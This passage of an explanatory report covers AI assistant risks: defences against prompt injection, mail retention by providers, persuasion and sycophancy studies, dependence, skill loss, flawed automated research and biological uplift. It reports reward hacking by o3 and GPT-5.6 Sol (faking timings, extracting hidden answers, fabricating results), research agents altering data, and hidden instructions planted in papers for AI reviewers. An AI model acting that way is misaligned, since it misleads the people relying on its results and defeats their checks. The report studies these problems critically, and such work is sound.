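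A developer can separate instructions from data by splitting the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the email but has no tools and can return only what the plan calls for, such as a meeting time. The scaffolding then carries out the plan. A stranger's email can't add a step because the planning model never receives it. But the assistant can't easily change its plan in response to what it reads, as it would need to if the landlord's email contained the task. CaMeL, a 2025 design that Google DeepMind helped develop, combines this approach with rules about where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

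That seems worth accepting for a much stronger guarantee, at least for routine errands. But separation alone doesn't ensure that the data is true, and the second model could still return the wrong meeting time or a false address for a colleague.

The developers of the bug-fixing assistant told the IBM team that an owner who tagged a bug was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner saw the formatted report, while the model read the underlying text, which could contain instructions that the formatting hid, so the owner had no real chance to refuse them. Approval would work better if the agent first chose an action and showed the user exactly what would happen, including the full address of any recipient. The developers of OpenClaw moved in this direction with a screen that shows pending actions and asks the user to approve them, though reviewing them takes time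 and patience.

None of these defences is enough alone, but they fail in different ways, so combining them helps. An assistant could use filters and a trained model for ordinary mail, work without access to passwords, and ask before sending anything to a new address. A user who doesn't want the assistant to send anything can turn sending off, which prevents more thefts than any of the more complicated measures.

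### What the provider keeps

A company that runs an assistant may hold copies of a user's mail long after the assistant has finished using it. In August 2026, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, complained that Instinct had sent her a summary of her mail after she disconnected her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database, the summary arrived three hours after she disconnected, and the last stored email was from before the disconnection. This supports the explanation that Instinct was reading its own copies and no longer had access to Gmail.

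The assistant also told Vo that the copies were in plain text, though that reply alone doesn't show how the company protects the data. Captain Compliance reports that another user, Peter Yang, could not get Instinct to delete his Gmail records, and that the company later added a setting for deleting outside data. Spear Street's known public reply to early users' security concerns is in the record of the unapproved email rather than Vo's complaint.

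Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after the incident, treats disconnecting and deleting as separate steps. Users can revoke Instinct's access to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google's calendar and documents. To delete data Instinct has already collected, they can request deletion or delete their account. Someone who only disconnects may reasonably think this data has been deleted too.

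According to the policy, Instinct doesn't train AI models on data it receives directly from Google Workspace. It trains on some other information unless the user opts out, and even then it may use material flagged for safety review. Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that the terms of service give the company a broad, perpetual licence to train on users' material.

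Google makes a similar distinction for Gemini. In April 2026 the company said that it does not train its main models on personal emails and that Gemini does not keep an email after completing a task. But Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* reports that when a user connects Gmail and other Google apps to Search, Google may train on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's emails and files, though not directly on the inbox. A summary could easily include what the user most wanted to keep private.

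Researchers at Google, with Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, published a report on 5 October warning that an assistant can reveal a secret even when no one attacks it, according to The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026). For example, it might tell a restaurant what its user can't eat and tell a pharmacy when the user takes medicine. Each needs the information it receives, but anyone who sees both messages could work out the user's illness. Asking the user to approve each message might not help, since neither looks like a leak on its own.

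The report calls information that survives after its source is gone a "ghost". If an assistant summarises an email about someone's salary and saves the summary, the salary stays in the assistant's memory even after the email is deleted, and the assistant could later pass it on. The researchers recommend giving assistants only the data they need, having them ask before they send sensitive information, and making sure their memory doesn't bring back deleted information.

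To forget what it learned from an email the user has deleted, an assistant would have to record which emails each memory came from. A memory such as "prefers morning flights" might come from thirty emails, and it isn't obvious what should happen when the user deletes one of them. If the assistant erases the memory, it becomes less useful whenever the user tidies their inbox. If it keeps the memory, it may also keep the detail the user was trying to remove.

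## How do assistants affect what people believe, decide and learn?

An assistant can affect its users through what it tells them, even if it never leaks their data or touches their accounts. It might change their opinions or tell them they are right when they aren't. Some people may come to depend on it for company, and others may never learn a skill because the assistant does the work. Researchers have studied all of these effects in randomised trials, but most of the trials were short.

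### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

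The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The AI did better than these debaters, even though they chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
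| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

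The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their judgments of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the number of false claims. So a model that is often wrong may persuade people about as well as one that is usually right.

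The comparison may have exaggerated the AI's lead, because speed mattered and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner with ready-made answers would be faster.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity brought in 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 brought in 21.3 pence more than the control. The stakes were very low, though, and participants were giving away money they had only just received.

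Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. It is still surprising that a single political chat, with a median length of 14 minutes, had any effect after so long.

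Assistants could be less or more persuasive in daily use than in the experiment. The researchers told the models to argue for one side and paid people to take part. In daily use, someone who asks for a recipe gets no political argument, and most people ignore unwanted political messages. But people return to the same assistant every day and may trust it more than they would trust a stranger. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

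The company behind a popular assistant already has people's attention, while a campaign or an advertiser would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

### Flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much sycophancy. One likely cause is the way developers train assistants. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r, usually with the formula

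P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If people choose the more agreeable of two equally useful answers 55% of the time, its score will be higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Training pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer every time, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

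Users' ratings of real conversations suggest that this problem exists outside the formula. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. The researchers also found that a scoring model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored riskier ones higher. Developers now use other training signals too, such as written principles, so approval is only part of what shapes an assistant.

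*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

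In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested whether such answers affect people. They asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict they had experienced with a chatbot for eight rounds, and randomly assigned each person to an agreeable version or a less agreeable one. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. People who used it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the less agreeable version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

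The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants nevertheless rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Lee said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that making the tone more neutral didn't help, because the effect depended on the AI's judgement of the user's actions.

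However, the live experiment only compared two chatbots. Part of the difference could be due to the less agreeable one persuading people that they were wrong, and the result doesn't show whether the agreeable one was worse than a loyal friend or no advice. Nobody heard the other side of these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards but didn't check whether anyone apologised. The experiment is still good evidence that an assistant's agreement can change how people judge their own behaviour.

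Flattery may do more damage when both parties to a dispute use an assistant. If two flatmates each describe an argument to an assistant and hear that they were right, neither has much reason to apologise.

### Emotional dependence

A chatbot can reply at any hour, and the user doesn't have to do anything for it in return. If this makes someone less likely to call a friend, they may become lonelier and then use the chatbot even more.

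*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the chatbot's mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported some differences between the groups, so news stories based on it may be out of date.

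People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to use it more. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might use chatbots more, or a break-up might cause both. The trial also can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games, for at least ten minutes on most days over three weeks. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in their relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others.

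That is reassuring about moderate use over a few weeks, but word games may be too easy a comparison. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues found that texting a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than talking to a highly supportive chatbot, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but might also reduce people's incentive to seek out others. So a chatbot could do no direct harm and still leave someone worse off than if they had texted a person.

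These trials report averages for groups of ordinary volunteers. If a chatbot badly harmed one person in a thousand, a trial with 981 people would probably include only one such person, and the average would hardly change.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

Researchers can find rare cases in usage records because the records cover so many people. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that Claude would give the user a false picture of reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risks in the rest from "none" to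 "severe".

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| A severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

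In one group of severe cases, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were following them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof and wrote things like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, people sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Risks of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software.

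Most of these ratings measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. A severe rating means only that Claude was in a position to mislead a user and handled it badly, or that the user deferred to it heavily. The researchers never saw what happened after a conversation ended. Their "signs" of actual harm come from what users typed, so they would miss a user who sent someone a message, regretted it and never mentioned it to Claude. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

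However, errors by the rating model could make these figures too high. The rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,500 ordinary conversations as severe, there would be about 600 false cases, more than half of the total. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is good agreement for most purposes, but it counts a conversation the model rated "severe" and a person rated "moderate" as a match, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,140 cases a person would confirm.

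The researchers also found that, among conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started giving feedback.

### Learning a skill

People learn partly by getting stuck and working out what went wrong. An assistant that supplies the answer removes some of that work, so they may learn less.

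Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for finished code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Those without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them something. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

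How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 65% or more |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 65% or more |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 65% or more |
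| Had the AI write everything | Under 40% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | Under 40% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors | Under 40% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts were also faster than every other group except those who had the AI write everything. So people may be able to use AI without learning less or taking much longer. But each group had between two and seven members, and the programmers chose their own approach. Someone keen to learn may both ask more questions and do better on a quiz, so telling everyone else to ask about concepts might help less than the table suggests.

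The quiz came straight after a single session, and people who use a library for months may catch up. A programmer who always has an assistant might not need to know the library at all. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without losing much control over their life.

The comparison with GPS is weaker for debugging, because programmers need that skill to check the AI's work. PocketOS lost its live database when an agent guessed what a command would delete, and a user who can't read the command has little chance of catching such a mistake. A company could also not notice the loss of skill for years, while its experienced staff still do the checking, and then find that nobody has learned to replace them.

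### Rare effects and a billion users

Like agents' mistakes, even rare effects add up, because AI assistants together have more than a billion weekly users. Sharma and colleagues consider a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, about 76,000 of those would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Health services and regulators would need to take that number seriously.

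But a large number of harmed users doesn't show that assistants make people worse off overall, because some of them would have come to similar harm anyway. A person who suspects that they are being followed might otherwise have found an online forum that agreed with them. The extra harm is

number of conversations × (rate with the assistant − rate without it)

If 0.06% of the same people would have ended up with an equally distorted belief without the chatbot, only about 16,000 of the 76,000 daily cases would be extra. If the rate without it were 0.09%, the chatbot would be preventing about 14,000 cases a day. Nobody has measured that rate, so we can't tell from the usage records which scenario is closer to the truth.

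Assistants can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which AI convinced people of such theories. A fair assessment would weigh the benefit to users who stop believing in a conspiracy theory against the harm to those who lose touch with reality.

The total effect also depends on whether assistants push people in the same direction. If an assistant's political errors are random, half of the misled users may move left and half right, which would barely change an election result. But a shift of even one or two points could decide a close vote if every copy of a popular assistant has the same slant.

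## Can the results of automated research be trusted?

A research agent can produce a paper that has working code and neat tables but reaches a false conclusion. Whether anyone finds out depends mostly on how easily others can check the result, which varies widely between fields. Most direct tests of such agents come from AI research, because an agent can do all of that work on a computer.

### How a finished paper can be wrong

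Machine learning researchers usually train a method on one part of a dataset and score it on another, the test set, which is kept out of training. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked how two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, carry out these steps. They invented a puzzle so that the answers could not have been in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the method has to learn a hidden rule that decides whether the row is acceptable.

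An agent can make a method look good by testing it on easy datasets. Luo and colleagues gave two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a list of 20 datasets and asked each to pick four. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list had no scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and mostly took the first four datasets on the list. Its choice of accuracy measure also depended on the order in which the instructions listed the options. Neither system seemed to choose measures because they made its results look better, but someone who read only the resulting paper could not tell that the choice was arbitrary.

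The systems also changed the data. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. In these runs it had used only part of the dataset or generated its own, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

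An agent that tries many versions of a method can also report only the best one. Suppose 20 versions would each get 70% of questions right in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 questions, each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or 72.7%. A paper could present this as an improvement, but that version would score only 70% on new questions.

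To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave each system five projects to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the best results during development had the worst test score, and vice versa. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the project with the worst development results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

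These flaws are hard to spot in the finished paper. When the researchers had a language model look for them, it was right about 51% of the time from the paper alone, little better than chance. With the code and the logs of the whole project, it was right 74% of the time. The two systems ran on models that are now old, and newer ones may make fewer arbitrary choices. But any system that selects its results by test score will exaggerate them, however good its model is.

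### Optimising the score

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI model, did this when METR asked it to write a faster program for a calculation. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer for comparison. o3's program found this answer and returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

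METR found that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. This was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies about 30% of runs. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring program. METR thinks this may explain the difference, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they used different scaffolding. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts when METR described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

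Newer models still do this. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number reliable. R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation mentions cases of the model "fabricating research results".

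A scientist who asks an agent to raise a number, such as the accuracy of a program that reads medical scans, gives it an opportunity to cheat. She can reduce the risk by keeping the test data and the scoring program where the agent can't reach them. They have to be well secured, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have been trying to find out how their scoring program worked.

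### Questions without a score

Answers to many research questions can't be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

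The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

They objected mostly to the agents' judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the tables project, the agent tried six statistics it had designed, found that none worked well and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion a "huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

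Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so time and money were not the main problem. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant manipulation of results. The agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misdescribed a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. So the numbers in these papers were more trustworthy than the conclusions. The agents had a better record than GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, but they used a different model and had no scoring program to exploit.

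Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still have a 25% chance of failing on both. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agent also had to produce a paper, so it could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

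The researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding, and saw many of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and better models have come out since. The study is good evidence that agents can do the engineering well and still produce poor research, but it doesn't show how long they will have this problem.

### More papers, with less informative writing

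People who use AI to write papers may also produce more of them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) up to June 2024. They looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts. They then compared authors' output before and after their first paper with these signs, and used similar authors who showed no signs of using AI as a comparison group.

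Adopting AI was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science). The increase was largest, at up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in a second language. For them, AI may remove a language barrier that had little to do with the quality of their science.

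These figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. The researchers could tell when someone started using AI only from that person's papers, so someone who was already about to finish several papers was more likely to be counted as a new user then. The detection method also misses people who heavily edit the AI's text.

The study also found that writing had become a worse guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with longer sentences and longer words were more likely to be published in a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer use accomplished prose as a rough sign of care will rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which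 would hurt the newcomers whom AI has helped.

More papers need not mean that science as a whole has become worse. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that 796 words, including "underscore", had become significantly more common after 2022, but most longer-term trends in vocabulary, structure and topics continued with little change. The use of scientific terms also kept increasing, so AI has not obviously filled papers with vague language. However, the study measured how papers are written, which does not show whether their results are correct.

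### References that do not exist

False references are easier to count than false results. A language model can make up a plausible title, authors and year. If the researcher doesn't check the reference, the paper cites evidence that nobody collected.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some references always fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models became common:

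invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

They estimated that by August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were invented. Assuming the trend up to August continued, they put the total for 2025 at 146,932 invented references across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests careless use of AI more often than wholesale fabrication.

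A study in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two studies, Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers in 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated, which would be one for every seven papers at about 51 references per paper. The methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications and could have missed many, while Zhao and colleagues measured an increase in unmatched references, which could include other kinds of error that have become more common.

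The studies found that fabricated references are becoming more common. In The Lancet's data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Smaller studies of particular conferences also found increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in papers at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

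An invented reference shows that the author failed to check something easy, though the paper's main result may still be true. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim could do more harm, and such citations are much harder to count.

### Pressure on peer review

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers to catch errors, but reviewers miss many invented references. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. Zhao and colleagues found that about 85% of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

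Conference review was unreliable before AI systems began writing papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that acceptance of an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence about the system that wrote it, especially if the developer submitted many papers and reports only the accepted ones.

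Some reviewers now also use AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Detectors make mistakes, so the true figure may be different. An AI review could be more thorough than one by a tired human, but an author can try to manipulate it. Luo and colleagues cite a report of researchers hiding messages in their papers to get favourable AI reviews, which is a form of prompt injection.

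In March 2026 ICML, another AI conference, used the same trick to catch reviewers. Its organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a chatbot include certain phrases in its review. They then rejected almost 500 papers because an author had used AI as a reviewer after agreeing not to. The trick catches only reviewers who give a chatbot the whole file and don't read its answer carefully.

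arXiv doesn't have peer review, but its moderators reject some submissions. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and opinion pieces only after a journal or conference has reviewed them, because it was receiving so many that AI had helped to write. Its moderators don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in submissions got past them, even though the papers they rejected had a much higher rate than those they accepted.

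### Ways of checking

Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is convincing, but checking whether its result is true usually requires more than reading it.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss | Usual cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | The formal statement may not match the original question | Little, once the proof is in a form a computer can read |
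| Rerunning the code | The same data and code give the same numbers | Bad data, or a result selected from many attempts | Minutes to days of computing |
| Independent replication | Other people get the result with new data | A mistake that both teams make | Weeks to years |
| Laboratory confirmation | The prediction holds in real materials or cells | Misread measurements, or effects that don't occur in patients | Days to years |

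Mathematical results are the easiest to check rigorously. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, gives the example of a neural network that found patterns in the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians then proved the results, so nobody needed to understand how the network had found them. Computer scientists can also easily check some claims, such as that a new program sorts a list correctly and faster than an old one. But the test has to be secure, as o3's trick with the timing shows.

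Rerunning code also takes little effort, if the researchers release what is needed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% had publicly available logs or the random starting values needed to reproduce a particular run. Without the logs, a reader can't see how many attempts the agent made before the one it reported.

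The number of attempts matters because a cheap agent can test many unlikely ideas. Suppose a fraction π of the ideas are true, and an experiment detects 80% of the true ones but also wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Then the share of confirmed ideas that are true is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

If half the ideas tested are true, 94% of the ideas that experiments confirm will be true. If an agent tests thousands of ideas and only one in a hundred is true, that share drops to 14%, even if every experiment is honest. Independently replicating the confirmed ideas once would raise it to about 72%. Replication is therefore especially valuable for automated research, but it can take years in medicine, psychology or ecology.

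Physical experiments can also mislead. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. The robot had mixed and heated real chemicals, so the dispute was about how to interpret the measurements.

### AI as a checker

Mo estimates that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The estimate assumes that the length of tasks agents can do keeps growing at its recent rate and that human checking doesn't improve at all. It is very speculative, because longer tasks don't translate directly into more papers, and people can use the same agents to check results with less work.

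An easy first step is to check that references exist, because a program can look up each title in a database. Agents can also rerun studies. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. An agent could try to reproduce every new paper that comes with data and code, which no journal could afford to pay people to do. This would also catch errors in human work, which are common. In a large 2015 project, only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results.

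It is less clear that AI can judge whether research is good. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study correctly kept rejecting the agents' two papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the AI that did the research, particularly if both run on the same model.

False alarms also limit the use of such checkers. Given logs and code, the auditor that Luo and colleagues built found 78% of the flaws it was looking for, but it also flagged 30% of cases without the flaw. If 100 of 1,000 papers had such a flaw, it would flag about 78 of them and 270 papers without it. Someone would have to examine all 348 to find the 78. That is still much less work than examining all 1,000, but it would miss the other 22 flawed papers.

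## Does AI make dangerous research easier?

Language models clearly help people with no biology training answer questions about dangerous biology, but it is much less clear that they help such people do the laboratory work. The main trial found no significant increase in success, but so few participants succeeded that it couldn't rule out a large increase. It also used models from mid-2025.

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used to help or to harm. A vaccine developer and an attacker may need the same facts about a virus, so a model's uplift matters more than whether it can provide those facts. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and a library.

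### What holds a would-be attacker back

Someone who wants to cause an outbreak needs information, the practical skill to use it, and materials and equipment. People who study the risk disagree about which of these is hardest to get.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) argues that expertise has been one of the most important barriers to dangerous research and that language models may be lowering it. Sceptics reply that much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. For example, an experienced biologist can often see that cells are unhealthy before any instrument shows it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

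Others think few attacks happen because few people want to carry one out. Thousands of biologists already have the knowledge and skill to do harm, and almost none of them try. But uplift is still a risk, because if AI gives the same abilities to many more people, a few of those people may intend harm.

A simple model shows how these barriers interact:

people able to attack = N × i × s × m

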